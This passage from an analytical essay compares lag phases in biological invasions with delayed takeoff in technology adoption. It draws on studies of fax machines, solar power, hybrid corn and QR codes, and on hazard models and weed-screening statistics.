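An introduced plant often leaves behind the insects that pollinate it or the fungi that feed its roots. *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* (Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a lag may last until the plant has evolved to manage without these partners or to work with new ones. Hummingbirds pollinate tree tobacco in South America, but the plant has switched to fertilising itself in regions without specialised bird pollinators. Foxgloves have evolved longer flower tubes since reaching the American tropics in about the 1850s, where hummingbirds began to visit them as well as bees. These examples show that plants can adapt within decades or centuries, but showing that adaptation ended a lag would require dating the change and the takeoff separately.

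Evolution can also speed up an invasion already under way. The individuals that travel furthest collect at the edge of the range, where they breed with one another and have offspring that travel further still. Haubrock and colleagues add that repeated introductions from different places can mix the genes of separate populations and often make the invader more successful. But they note that spread can also accelerate without evolution, when rare long-distance jumps start new colonies far ahead of the main population.

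Researchers sometimes credit adaptation with ending a lag that may not have existed. *Monitoring the Invasion of Spartina alterniflora from 1993 to 2014* attributes a lag in the spread of cordgrass in Yueqing Bay, China, to adaptation and an Allee effect. But during that lag, from 1993 to 1996, the area of cordgrass grew from 4 to 96 hectares. It almost tripled every year, so this was at most an apparent lag.

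Product improvement is the technological counterpart of adaptation. Engineers can improve a product steadily for years without attracting many buyers, then see demand jump once it becomes cheap or reliable enough.

### How steady progress can cause a sudden takeoff

Suppose a product costs $1,000 and its price falls by 10% a year. One person in a hundred is an enthusiast who will buy it at any price. Everyone else has a maximum price they will pay, and about two thirds of these maximums lie between $450 and $550. The last column shows what would happen if the maximums were spread evenly from zero to $1,000 instead.

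| Year | Price | Owners, limits clustered near $500 | Owners, limits spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | $810 | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | $656 | 1.1% | 35% |
| 5 | $590 | 4% | 42% |
| 6 | $531 | 27% | 47% |
| 7 | $478 | 67% | 53% |
| 8 | $430 | 92% | 57% |

The price falls at the same rate throughout, and only the buyers' limits differ between the columns. When the limits cluster, ownership barely moves for four years and then rises from 4% to 67% in two. An analyst who looked only at ownership in year four could not have known this was a hidden lag. Someone who also knew the price trend and had asked people what they would pay could have predicted the takeoff to within about a year.

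Reliability can work in the same way. Suppose an AI system does a task in 20 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the system gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. Suppose also that each success saves a worker an hour and each failure takes two hours to find and repair.

| Reliability per step | 20-step tasks completed | Average hours saved per 20-step task | 100-step tasks completed |
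|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −0.9 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.5 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.9 | 90% |

The tool starts to save time on 20-step tasks when it gets 98% of steps right. A sensible firm would not use it at 97% but would use it every day at 99%, even though a benchmark that measured single steps would show only a small improvement.

Real systems can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes. If the system in the top row caught every error and retried the step once, it would complete 95% of its 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Better error-checking could therefore produce the jump even if the system's first-try accuracy on each step stayed the same.

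In both examples, use takes off only because many users cross their threshold at about the same time. Under the same assumptions about time saved and lost, 100-step tasks become worthwhile only at 99.6% reliability per step, and a hospital where mistakes are dangerous would want higher reliability still. If thresholds vary that much, many small takeoffs could add up to gradual growth, as when industries adopt AI at different times. The arithmetic supports a forecast of sudden takeoff across the economy only if the thresholds are close together.

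### A change in the surroundings

The eastern gem clam lived in California's Bodega Harbor for more than 40 years without spreading far. European green crabs then arrived and reduced the number of native clams by more than 90%, and the gem clam population exploded. According to Science News' *Bivalve Takeover*, the ecologist Edwin Grosholz concluded from decades of monitoring and his own experiments that the crabs had removed the gem clam's competitors. This explanation has stronger evidence than most explanations of a lag because the experiments tested the proposed cause directly.

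More often, researchers have to infer the cause from timing. A predatory water flea stayed rare for decades in four North American lakes, then became abundant in all of them in the 1990s and 2000s. *Early presence of Bythotrephes cederströmii* argues that a single regional cause is likely, because coincidence would not explain the similar timing across separate lakes. One candidate is the unusually cool summer of 1992, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

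A species can also survive in a small refuge until conditions outside improve. On the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, an introduced blowfly probably lived at first in the heated buildings of a research station, where supply ships may have kept bringing more flies. A warming climate then probably helped it establish on the islands, according to *Climate Change Helps Polar Invasives Establish and Flourish*. Government laboratories and subsidised trials can keep a technology going in much the same way.

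Outside shocks can change demand for a technology very quickly. Video meeting software had been available for years, but demand for it jumped in 2020 when Covid-19 lockdowns kept people from meeting in person.

Some introduced species lack a partner they need to spread. Moles and colleagues write that pines have spread poorly in parts of Argentina because the soil lacks the fungi that live on their roots. They warn that foresters who add these fungi to help their plantations may also be removing that barrier. In an experiment they describe, lodgepole pine seedlings gained twice as much mass with soil microbes from the tree's native range as with microbes from its introduced range.

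A technology can lack a complement in the same way, as electric motors did until factory owners redesigned their buildings. Katz and Shapiro give the example of computers, which are worth more when more people own similar ones, because a larger market attracts more software. They describe the same relationship for video games, video players and record players, and a similar one for repair services, which tend to be better for popular products.

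A good product can stall when developers wait for users before they write software and users wait for software before they buy. Users lack a complement and developers lack a critical mass of users, so the two causes of the lag are hard to separate. AI firms may face a similar problem, because suppliers have little reason to develop equipment and training designed for AI until enough customers want them.

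### Where the comparison with species fails

Research on AI and biological invasions mainly uses AI as a tool. *AI and Big Data for invasion biology*, for instance, is a guide to using AI to find invasive species and forecast their populations. No published study appears to have applied invasion lags to the spread of AI itself, so the comparison is an analogy, and it calls for caution for several reasons.

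A plant changes during its lag only through evolution, which has no aim and takes generations, whereas engineers can find out why customers are not buying a product and fix the problem within months. The product that takes off may have little in common with the one people first ignored, which makes it unclear when its lag began. If a company replaces the model, price and interface, an analyst could count one product with a long lag or several failures followed by a quick success.

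Unlike seeds and moths, buyers also look ahead. Demand for fax machines depends partly on how large people expect the network to become, according to a reference article on FindLaw. In the earlier example, if every firm expected 800 firms to own a machine, 800 would buy one immediately at $160 and there would be no lag. If every firm expected nobody else to buy, the network would never start, even at a much lower price. Looking ahead can also lengthen a lag. When a product costs $478 and gets 10% cheaper every year, a customer willing to pay $500 can save $48 by waiting a year.

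Firms spend money to end a lag. A fax company could give machines to the 200 keenest firms, which would cost $32,000 if each machine costs $160 to make, and a few more sales would then carry the network past its tipping point. OpenAI similarly let people use ChatGPT for free. With invasive species, governments usually try to prolong the lag. Where Vercken and colleagues collected their data, the authorities were spraying some new gypsy moth colonies to slow the spread.

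But a technology in a lag also needs that spending to survive, while a sycamore can stand in a park for 300 years without any. A company may abandon a promising product after three bad years. Engineers and marketing budgets should make lags shorter on average for technologies than for plants, but fewer products could survive the lag because investors lose patience.

The mathematics of thresholds applies to both species and technologies because it is the same whether $N$ counts moths or customers. But the average lag of 40 years that Robeck and colleagues found in plant records does not carry over to software. It reflects how fast plants reproduce and how far their seeds travel, and neither has an equivalent in software that people can download in a minute.

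## How long past technologies stayed flat, and how many never rose

Researchers have also measured how long technologies spread slowly at first, though in much smaller samples than the plant studies. Their averages range from 16 to 45 years, largely because they defined the start and end of this period differently.

### What the researchers timed

Ortt (2010), in *Are the Pre-Diffusion Phases Shortening?*, studied 53 high-tech products invented between 1837 and 1998. The time from the first demonstration of a technology to the start of large-scale production and diffusion averaged 16 years but varied widely.

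Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured a longer period for 13 innovations, from the first laboratory test until the number in use reached 20% of its eventual peak. The median was 32 years. LCD televisions took 20 years and cars took 69.

*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) covers 16 technologies that produce or use energy, from steam engines to mobile phones. It measures the time from when a firm began to sell a continuing series of products to when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. This took four years for a refining process and 85 years for the stationary steam engine.

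In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long after its invention each of 15 technologies came into use in each of 166 countries. The average was 45 years, but much of that is the time a technology takes to cross borders, so it is a poor guide to lags in the country that had the technology first.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
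|---|---|---|---|
| Ortt | First demonstration | Start of large-scale diffusion | 16 years (mean) |
| Bento and Wilson | First continuing series of sales | 2.5% of potential users | 22 years (mean) |
| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | 32 years (median) |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | First use in a given country | 45 years (mean) |

These figures are lengths of time, not growth rates, so we can't use them to distinguish a real lag from an apparent one. A product that doubled steadily every two years would also take 22 years to grow from 0.01% of its peak to 20%.

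The studies also disagree about whether the wait is getting shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies reached other countries sooner. Gross and colleagues found that recent products seemed to spread more quickly, but they warn that their sample is too small to confirm a trend. Bento and Wilson saw no clear trend, and Ortt found no proof that waits are getting shorter. Ortt's result is more striking because this kind of sample should favour short waits among recent products. A product invented in 1998, for example, could complete its wait before the study appeared in 2010 only if that wait lasted 12 years or less.

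Ideas may therefore spread between countries faster than they used to, while preparing a new kind of product for the mass market still takes about as long as it did. Epoch AI's data on adoption by the first 10% of American households also suggest this.

### How the choice of dates changes the answer

Philipp Reis transmitted sound by wire in 1863, and Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his telephone in 1876. The first commercial use, as a burglar alarm, came in 1877. Ortt and Schoormans (2004) point out in *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies* that the telephone took either 14 years or one year to reach the market, depending on whether Reis or Bell is counted as the inventor.

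Bento and Wilson show how large this problem can become by giving both their preferred estimate for each technology and the longest period that any reasonable pair of dates would allow.

| Technology | Preferred estimate | Longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 15 years | 115 years |
| Electric bicycles | 35 years | 114 years |
| Cars | 23 years | 82 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 55 years |
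| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 20 years | 27 years |
| Mean of all 16 | 22 years | 75 years |

People first used wind turbines to make electricity, and first rode electric bicycles, in the 1890s. Continuous commercial production began almost a century later, in Denmark and China respectively. A reader could cite the right-hand column as evidence that technologies have long lags, or the left-hand column as evidence that they don't.

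The measured lag also depends on the end date. Gross and colleagues were surprised that the car took 69 years, from 1885 to 1954, but cars had replaced horses on American roads long before 1954. The end date is so late because they compare each year's cars with the largest number ever in use, and Americans kept buying more cars for decades. Cars were already changing the country during much of this supposed wait.

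For a product already on sale, the time since its invention matters little. It is more useful to know that the innovations Gross and colleagues studied typically took 18 years to get from market launch to 20% of peak use. Video recorders took only eight. British power companies reached that level with efficient gas turbines in five years, but only after a 15-year moratorium on gas generation had ended.

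Technologies that fit into existing systems tended to have shorter formative phases. Jet aircraft could use existing airports, and their formative phase lasted seven years. Steam engines needed new skills and institutions, and often new uses. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies into these groups by their own judgement, so the pattern is suggestive at best. They found no such pattern for machine size.

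### The fax machine

Ortt and Schoormans describe companies introducing fax, withdrawing it and trying again between Bain's patent and the 1980s. A commercial service linked Paris and Lyon in the 1860s, and people later faxed photographs to newspapers and weather charts to ships. Fax began to spread widely in Japan around 1960. The rival service, telex, could transmit only a limited set of characters, which made it a poor fit for written Japanese.

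The break came later in the United States and is easier to date. Demand grew by about 20% a year in the early 1980s, according to Economides and Himmelberg, then sped up in 1986 and more than doubled in both 1987 and 1988. The research firm CAP International estimated that Americans installed 190,000 machines in 1986 and 460,000 in 1987, Tech Monitor reported. The doubling time for demand fell from about four years to less than one, so a real lag had ended.

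Better and cheaper machines clearly helped to end it. Japanese manufacturers replaced mechanical parts with electronic circuits, which cut the time to send a page from six minutes to ten seconds, according to Time's *Just the Fax, Ma'am*. Economides and Himmelberg put the average price at more than $2,000 in the early 1980s, $500 in 1985 and $250 in 1987. (Time gives much higher prices for about the same date, with the cheapest machine at $900, so the levels are doubtful even if the direction is not.)

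But most of that price drop came before 1987. Economides and Himmelberg suggest that buyers waited while prices were falling quickly and bought once the decline slowed. They also credit network effects. Their statistical model supports this, but it uses at most 15 yearly observations. The model also implies that each additional machine adds more value than the one before, which they admit is "somewhat troubling".

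Forecasters missed the takeoff even while it was happening. In 1987 Time reported that annual American sales were expected to rise from 250,000 to 400,000 by 1990, which is 17% a year, close to the pace of the early 1980s. By CAP's count, sales in 1987 alone exceeded 400,000.

The success was also brief. By 2010, Thean writes, the fax was all but obsolete.

### QR codes

The Japanese company Denso developed the QR code in 1994 to track car parts, and it worked well in factories. It became an international standard in June 2000, according to ANZ Bluenotes (2021), and Sharp began selling a phone that could scan it in 2002, according to Microsoft. Yet consumers supposedly ignored it until Covid-19.

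The figures for American consumers come from Comscore's *14 Million Americans Scanned QR Codes on their Mobile Phones* (2011) and ABA Journal's *Going Viral*, which quotes several market researchers.

| Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Mobile users who scanned a code that month | 14 million (6.2%) |
| 2013 | Smartphone users who had ever scanned one | 21% |
| 2019 | Smartphone users who scanned one that year | 52.6 million |
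| After the pandemic began | Estimate of users for the year | 83.4 million |

The last two rows fit badly with the usual story, told in ABA Journal, that the codes confused people until the pandemic made them popular. More than 50 million Americans were already scanning codes in 2019, and the later figure is 59% higher. The number of users therefore grew by 26% a year if the later figure refers to 2021, or by 17% if it refers to 2022, which is healthy growth but doesn't look like a takeoff.

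The earlier rows cannot show whether growth was slower before 2019, because they measure different things. According to Microsoft, use grew steadily through the 2010s. The evidence for a real lag in the number of users is therefore weak. There may have been a lag in depth of use, which these figures do not measure.

The main technical obstacle, the need to install a separate app to read a QR code, had also disappeared before the pandemic. Apple built a scanner into the iPhone's camera in 2017, and Android phones gained one too. Restaurants that wanted to get rid of paper menus in 2020 could rely on customers already having a scanner.

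### Solar power

Physicists had known since the 1870s that light could produce a current in selenium. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, and a year later it was powering telephone lines in Georgia with an outdoor solar panel. Gross and colleagues, who timed the sale of solar electricity to the German grid, count 37 years from that cell to its arrival on the market. This is the longest development stage in their sample. Satellites were using solar cells by 1958, so the same count for power in space would be four years.

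World production of solar cells rose from about 46 megawatts in 1990 to about 280 in 2000 and about 24,000 in 2010. Growth averaged about 20% a year in the first decade and more than 50% in the second, which suggests a real lag that ended around 2000. Subsidies most likely caused the acceleration. In 2000 Germany began to guarantee high prices for solar electricity, and the resulting orders helped manufacturers expand and cut costs.

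After that, solar only seemed to lag. It still supplied a tiny share of the world's electricity in 2009, but it was growing very quickly. That year the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's solar capacity would rise from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, though the industry's output had recently been growing several times as fast. The agency bases such projections on government policies, which did become more generous. Even so, a forecaster could have done better without foreseeing a new takeoff, because capacity grew by about 34% a year from 2009 to 2023, more slowly than production had been growing before the projection.

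### Hybrid corn

Breeders produce hybrid corn seed by crossing selected lines, and the crop gave higher yields than ordinary corn. The economist Zvi Griliches compared its spread across American states in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). In Iowa, it grew from about 10% of the corn acreage in 1936 to 90% roughly four years later. Alabama reached 10% about a decade after Iowa did.

Griliches found that for much of the delay in the South, farmers had no suitable hybrid corn to plant. A hybrid bred for Iowa's soil and summers did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn the most, which were those with a lot of corn grown close together. Griliches separated availability from acceptance, meaning how fast farmers switched once they could buy good seed. They switched faster where hybrids raised their income more.

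Griliches could describe the spread within each state with a logistic curve, which has no separate slow phase. Alabama started later because no suitable hybrid was available there yet, so its delay was not a lag phase in the strict sense. An observer who treated hybrid corn as one product, available everywhere once Iowans could buy it, would have seen a long lag in the South and probably attributed it to the farmers.

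### Technologies that stalled or collapsed

In 1940 David Sarnoff, president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), told shareholders about three new services that could extend the use of radio: FM broadcasting, television and facsimile. Sarnoff used "facsimile" to mean newspapers sent by radio to a printer at home. According to Invention & Technology's *Delivering The Fax*, President Roosevelt expected ordinary citizens to get their morning papers this way, and more than 20 stations made such broadcasts in the 1930s and 1940s.

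RCA's machine took more than 18 minutes to send a page by radio. Of the 37 stations with permission to test the service in the late 1930s, only four were still broadcasting it when the United States entered the war. Later, 20 broadcasters paid for a better system that could send four pages in 15 minutes. The *Miami Herald* published several radio editions each weekday for about a year from 1948, but the service had almost vanished a few years later.

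Its backers had solved the speed problem but misjudged what people wanted. Many of them worked for newspapers and assumed that readers needed news in print, but television turned out to be good enough. A forecaster who saw the new machines in 1945 might reasonably have thought that a lag was about to end.

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen, did even worse. The company showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month. Executives predicted a million sets by 1980. The service never reached 500 subscribers, and AT&T dropped it during the 1970s.

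Video calls are now routine, so whether they count as a lag or a failure depends on what is being classified. Video calling as a single technology had a lag of about fifty years, but the Picturephone failed as a product. The radio newspaper is hard to classify for the same reason, since it was a form of fax, which later became common. Most people who funded either product still lost their money.

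3D television failed differently, because its sales did take off. Manufacturers shipped about 2 million sets in 2010, 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012, according to the research firm DisplaySearch. But viewers disliked the glasses and had little to watch in 3D. The sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013, and by 2017 the last big manufacturers had dropped the feature. Sales had risen much faster than use because many customers simply wanted a good television, and the one they bought included 3D.

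### Why the samples contain mostly successes

None of these three failures would qualify for the samples described earlier. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, partly because successful ones have better records. Bento and Wilson chose only technologies that had reached a mass market. A study of how long technologies take to reach wide use can hardly include those that never reached it, because there is no duration to measure.

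Grübler writes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of "nonstarters". One of his examples is the spark arrester, a device meant to stop sparks from wood-burning locomotives from setting fire to forests and houses. American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on spark arresters during the nineteenth century. None solved the problem, which ended when railways switched to diesel and electric engines.

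George Castellion and Stephen Markham concluded in *New Product Failure Rates* (2013) that about 40% of new products fail, not the 80% or more that people often claim. Their rate covers products that companies decided to launch, most of them variations on something already on sale. A new flavour of yoghurt, for example, can succeed by meeting a modest sales target, so the rate is little guide to how often a wholly new kind of product takes off. Estimating that would require a list of such products drawn up before anyone knew the results, like the planting lists that Kowarik used for trees.

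An average wait calculated only from successful technologies can make one that has been flat for nearly that long seem due to take off, even though its chance of success has fallen. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new technologies will eventually reach a mass market, half of them within 16 years. At the start, each technology has a 20% chance. After 16 years, 90 are still waiting and only 10 of them will succeed, so the chance has fallen to 11%. If half of the remaining successes arrive in the next 16 years, it falls to about 6%.

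### The saddle

Sales of a new product often fall sharply some years after takeoff and then recover, a pattern marketing researchers call a saddle. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, looked for saddles in the sales of ten household products across 19 countries between 1950 and 2008. They counted a saddle as starting when sales dropped at least 10% below their peak and stayed down for at least two years.

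Of the 156 cases in which a product had taken off in a country, 148 (95%) met that test. On average, sales began to fall nine years after takeoff, when about 30% of households owned the product. They dropped by 29% at the lowest point. Sales passed their old peak in 120 of the cases, after an average of eight years.

| | Kitchen and laundry | Information and entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle started | 99% | 88% |
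| Years from takeoff to first fall | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Saddle started and sales recovered | 86% | 61% |
| Years to recover, where they did | 8.5 | 6.6 |

The 95% figure depends on a generous definition. Some earlier researchers used a stricter test, a fall of about 20% or more followed by a full recovery, and only 46% of the cases in which a product took off meet it. The sample also excludes any product with less than ten years of data in a country, so it probably misses some that collapsed quickly.

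Ownership can keep rising while sales fall, because a family that bought a dishwasher last year does not need another. Average ownership was 31% when the saddles began and 41% when sales recovered. An analyst tracking ownership would have seen only slower growth, even as manufacturers faced falling sales and possible layoffs.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested three explanations for the falls in sales. Recessions helped to explain the falls for kitchen appliances. In Germany, for example, dishwasher sales peaked in 1973 and fell with the economy in 1974. Recessions made no clear difference for computers, video recorders and similar products. Sales of those products tended to start falling at a similar level of ownership in different countries, which fits the idea of a "chasm" between enthusiasts and more cautious buyers who do not take advice from them. The similar levels might also mean that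 sellers had run out of households with money to spare.

The third explanation was new technology. Sales of both kinds of product were more likely to fall in years with many important patents, perhaps because customers were waiting for a better model. For the entertainment group, patents also made a recovery more likely, which is plausible if the better model eventually arrived. Patents are therefore a poor guide to whether sales will rise or fall next.

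In a test on four recent products, Chandrasekaran and Tellis's model was off by an average of 2.4 years in predicting when sales would start to fall. Predicting when sales will fall also doesn't show whether they will recover. DVD player sales fell in ten of the countries and had recovered in one by the end of the data.

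## Which signs have predicted takeoff

Since the 1990s, marketing researchers have tried to predict when a new product will take off, mostly from its price, the number of firms selling it and its progress in other countries. Ecologists face a similar task when they decide whether to let a new plant into a country. Several signs match past takeoffs quite well. But researchers have nearly always looked for these signs in products they already knew had succeeded, which is much easier than picking the next success from many products with tiny sales.

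### How a hazard model works

Most of these studies use a hazard model, like the one Duncan applied to garden plants, to estimate a product's chance of taking off in the next year if it has not done so yet. The usual form is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline chance of takeoff for a product that has been on sale for $t$ years, $x$ measures the sign, and $\beta$ is the weight that best fits the dates of past takeoffs. If $\beta$ is zero, the sign does not change the chance of takeoff.

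Suppose the baseline is 10% every year, and $x$ is 1 for products that show a certain sign and 0 for the rest. If $\beta$ is 0.69, then $e^{\beta}$ is about 2, so a product with the sign has a 20% chance of taking off each year. Over five years, its chance is 67%, compared with 41% for a product without the sign.

The formula assumes that a sign multiplies the chance of takeoff by the same factor in year two as in year twenty, which may not be true. It also describes only an association, so if rising sales let manufacturers cut prices, a falling price will get a large weight even if it did nothing to cause the takeoff.

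Duncan's model also drew on plants that had never escaped, but the main studies of product takeoff left out products that never took off. Their models can therefore estimate when a successful product will take off, but not whether a new product will take off at all.

### Price and early sales

In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis dated each takeoff to the first year in which sales growth crossed a threshold that is higher when sales are small. This rule identified the takeoff correctly in more than 90% of their product categories.

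The 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch, compared with 18 years for earlier products. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its starting level, and penetration, the share of the market that had already bought the product, was 1.7%. Many takeoffs happened when the price was near $1,000, $500 or $100.

In Golder and Tellis's hazard model, takeoff was strongly linked to both price and penetration. The model's forecasts missed the takeoff date by an average of 1.9 years when made at launch and 1.2 years when made one year ahead. Golder and Tellis consider this a great improvement on assuming that every product takes six years to take off, and an even greater one on managers' own forecasting. Many of the managers they spoke to did not know that most successful new products have a distinct takeoff, and their forecasts tended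 to show sales rising in a straight line.

The typical error of 1.9 years, almost a third of the average wait, is still large for anyone who has to act on the forecast. A one-year forecast that is usually wrong by more than a year is of limited help to a manager deciding whether to fund a product for another year.

The average price at takeoff is an even less useful signal. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) reports that personal computer prices fell by about 20% a year after 1974 and that sales took off in 1982, when they rose by 291%. At that pace, the price would have passed the average takeoff level, 63% of the starting price, in about 1976, so anyone relying on that signal would have expected the takeoff six years too early. The average also varies between samples. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) found that the prices of energy technologies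 had fallen to 43% of their introductory level by the end of the formative phase, and it cites 52% for seven consumer electronics products.

Golder and Tellis acknowledge that their explanatory variables are endogenous, meaning that sales may affect the signs as well as the other way round. This is clearly a problem for penetration, which adds up past sales and so rises when sales rise. A product that grows at a constant rate will also reach 1.7% penetration at some point, although any lag before then is only apparent.

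### Competing firms

Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argue instead that sales are low at first because the first versions of a product are primitive. New firms then enter the market and improve the product, and demand rises even if the price does not fall. They tested this on 30 innovations sold in the United States over about 150 years, from sewing machines to mobile phones, and found that the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than price or anything else they measured.

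In all of these markets, the number of firms jumped before sales did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* Sales of turbojet engines took off while their price was rising. "Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off," Agarwal told the magazine. She and Bayus suggest more firms can also bring more shops, more advertising and more pressure to build what the product needs, such as roads and petrol stations for cars.

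Bayus and colleagues later published figures for the same 30 markets. The median wait was ten years, and these seven cover the full range:

| Product | First sold | Years to takeoff | New firms as a share of all firms, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact disc player | 1983 | 2 | 81% |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 3 | 65% |
| Radio | 1919 | 4 | 67% |
| Personal computer | 1974 | 8 | 40% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1911 | 23 | 13% |
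| Dishwasher | 1915 | 30 | 5% |
| Electric blanket | 1915 | 37 | 6% |

Part of this striking pattern may come from how the last column is calculated. Every firm is new in a market's first year. If one firm in five is new in each later year, the average yearly share of new firms is 60% for a product that takes off after two years and 24% for one that takes off after twenty, even though firms entered both markets at the same rate. Three firms in the first year and five more in the second would give exactly the compact disc figure.

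Forecasters also cannot calculate the average over the whole wait until the wait is nearly over. The jump in the number of firms is more useful to them because they can see it as it happens. Even if the jump does not cause takeoff, it may show that well-informed people expect one, though such people can be wrong, as the backers of the radio newspaper were.

### How price and entry affect each other

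Golder and Tellis's results suggest that firms should cut prices to bring on a takeoff, while Agarwal and Bayus's suggest that they should welcome competitors. Bayus and colleagues objected that both studies treated price and entry as if neither affected the other. They estimated two equations together, one for how quickly firms entered and one for how quickly prices fell.

Bayus and colleagues found that the entry of new firms and falling prices affected each other. When the share of a market's firms that were new in a given year was ten percentage points higher, prices fell about four percentage points a year faster. But in a market with average research spending, the share of new firms was about five points lower when prices fell ten percentage points a year faster. They explain that outsiders take falling prices as a sign that the market is already competitive and little profit is left.

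A price cut could therefore attract buyers but also deter firms that would have improved the product. In the model, the effect on firms was larger, so faster price falls went with a later takeoff. The direct effects of price and penetration, which Golder and Tellis had found to be strong signs of takeoff, could not be distinguished from zero.

These estimates do not settle the dispute. They come from only 30 markets and use the same measure of entry, which is automatically higher when the wait is short. That may be why the estimated effect of entry is so large. One extra percentage point raises the yearly chance of takeoff by about 17%, and few real causes have effects that large. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to, since a computer that does twice as much for the same money is effectively cheaper for the buyer.

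Bayus and colleagues defend their decision to study only successes by pointing to slow ones such as the vacuum cleaner. A researcher in 1925 would have called it a failure, because sales were negligible more than ten years after launch, yet it took off in 1934. This is a good example of a hidden lag, but a model fitted only to successes could not have helped that researcher distinguish the vacuum cleaner from a real failure, because the data show only how slow successes differ from fast ones.

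### Products that fit what people already have

A product's fit with existing systems is visible on the day it goes on sale, unlike a price cut or a rush of competitors. Bento and colleagues tested this sign on 15 energy technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones, in the countries where each first spread. They set the end of the formative phase at 2.5% of the potential market, as Bento and Wilson's earlier study did. They classed compact fluorescent bulbs, electric bicycles, nuclear power and wind power as substitutes, meaning they replaced something in an existing market and used existing infrastructure. A compact fluorescent bulb, for example, screws into an ordinary socket.

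At any given time, substitutes were 1.7 to 4.3 times as likely as other technologies to finish the formative phase, depending on which other variables the model included. Sales growth also made finishing more likely. Newer technologies took longer once the model allowed for the other variables, contrary to the usual assumption. Larger and more expensive technologies finished sooner, which surprised Bento and colleagues. They attribute this result to nuclear reactors and jet aircraft, which governments had rushed to develop during the Second World War with little regard for cost.

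The finding on substitutes is plausible, but there are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Each of the 15 technologies can leave its formative phase only once, yet 67% of the 1,049 yearly observations are counted as showing that event, apparently because a technology keeps the label in every year after it passes 2.5%. The model therefore relies heavily on years after a technology had already left its formative phase. Bento and colleagues adjust for the relatedness of observations of the same technology, but this corrects only the margin of error, not the estimate. They also report that several signs violated the model's assumption of a constant multiplying factor, so they interpret only the direction of the effects.

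A simpler check is less encouraging. Bento and Wilson's earlier estimates give formative phases of 15 years for wind power, 20 for fluorescent bulbs and 35 for electric bicycles. The average of these three is 23 years, slightly longer than the mean of 22 for all the technologies in that study. The result also depends on who classifies the technologies. Jet aircraft are not among the four substitutes, although they could use existing airports and had a short formative phase.

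### Takeoff somewhere else

If a product has already taken off in one country, we know that it can take off. Success abroad is therefore one of the few signs that help predict whether a product will take off, and not only when.

The first large international study (Tellis, Stremersch and Yin, 2003) covered 137 product launches in 16 European countries. The wait for takeoff varied widely between countries, which the researchers attributed more to national culture than to economic differences. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2008) extended the work to 16 products in 31 countries, covering 430 combinations of product and country. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway, followed by the other Nordic countries, the United States and parts of central Europe. The study tested 12 possible influences, and those that mattered included culture, wealth, product type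 and earlier takeoffs. Over time, the wait became shorter and differed less between countries.

Other researchers have since estimated how much a takeoff in each country affects each of the others. They let the effect differ by direction, since a success in a large, closely watched market might influence a neighbouring market more than a success in the neighbouring market would influence the large one.

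Some of this apparent influence may only reflect a shared cause. If a Japanese factory halves the cost of a product, the product may take off in Japan one year and in Germany two years later, even if no German noticed what the Japanese were buying. Takeoff in one country would still help forecast takeoff in another, but the delay can be very long. Fax began to spread widely in Japan around 1960, about 25 years before it took off in the United States.

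Energy technologies give weaker support. Bento and colleagues expected later countries to have shorter formative phases because they could learn from earlier ones. They found no clear difference between the first group of countries and the next, and only some sign of faster progress in the last group. Later countries still have to train people and adapt the technology to local conditions.

### What weed screening can and cannot predict

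Ecologists have been more systematic in using a species' success elsewhere as a predictor. Since 1997, Australia has screened proposed plant imports with 49 questions about a plant's history, biology and preferred climate. Several are about whether the plant has escaped or become a weed in other countries. Officials refuse entry to plants that score above 6, admit those that score below 1, and look more closely at the rest.

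Researchers have tested the questions on plants introduced long before. In 2008 Doria Gordon and colleagues compared such tests from Australia, New Zealand, Hawaii, Florida, the Czech Republic and several other places. The system rejected about 90% of the plants that had become major invaders and accepted about 70% of those that had not invaded. It did about as well abroad as in Australia, even though it was designed for Australian conditions.

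Those figures are better than anything in the marketing studies, mainly because they include plants that failed to spread. The screening system still produces many false alarms when invaders are rare. Suppose officials screen 1,000 plants, and the system stops 90% of the future invaders and rejects or holds back 30% of the other plants.

| Future invaders per 1,000 plants | Invaders stopped | Harmless plants stopped | Share of stopped plants that would invade |
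|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| 100 | 90 | 270 | 25% |

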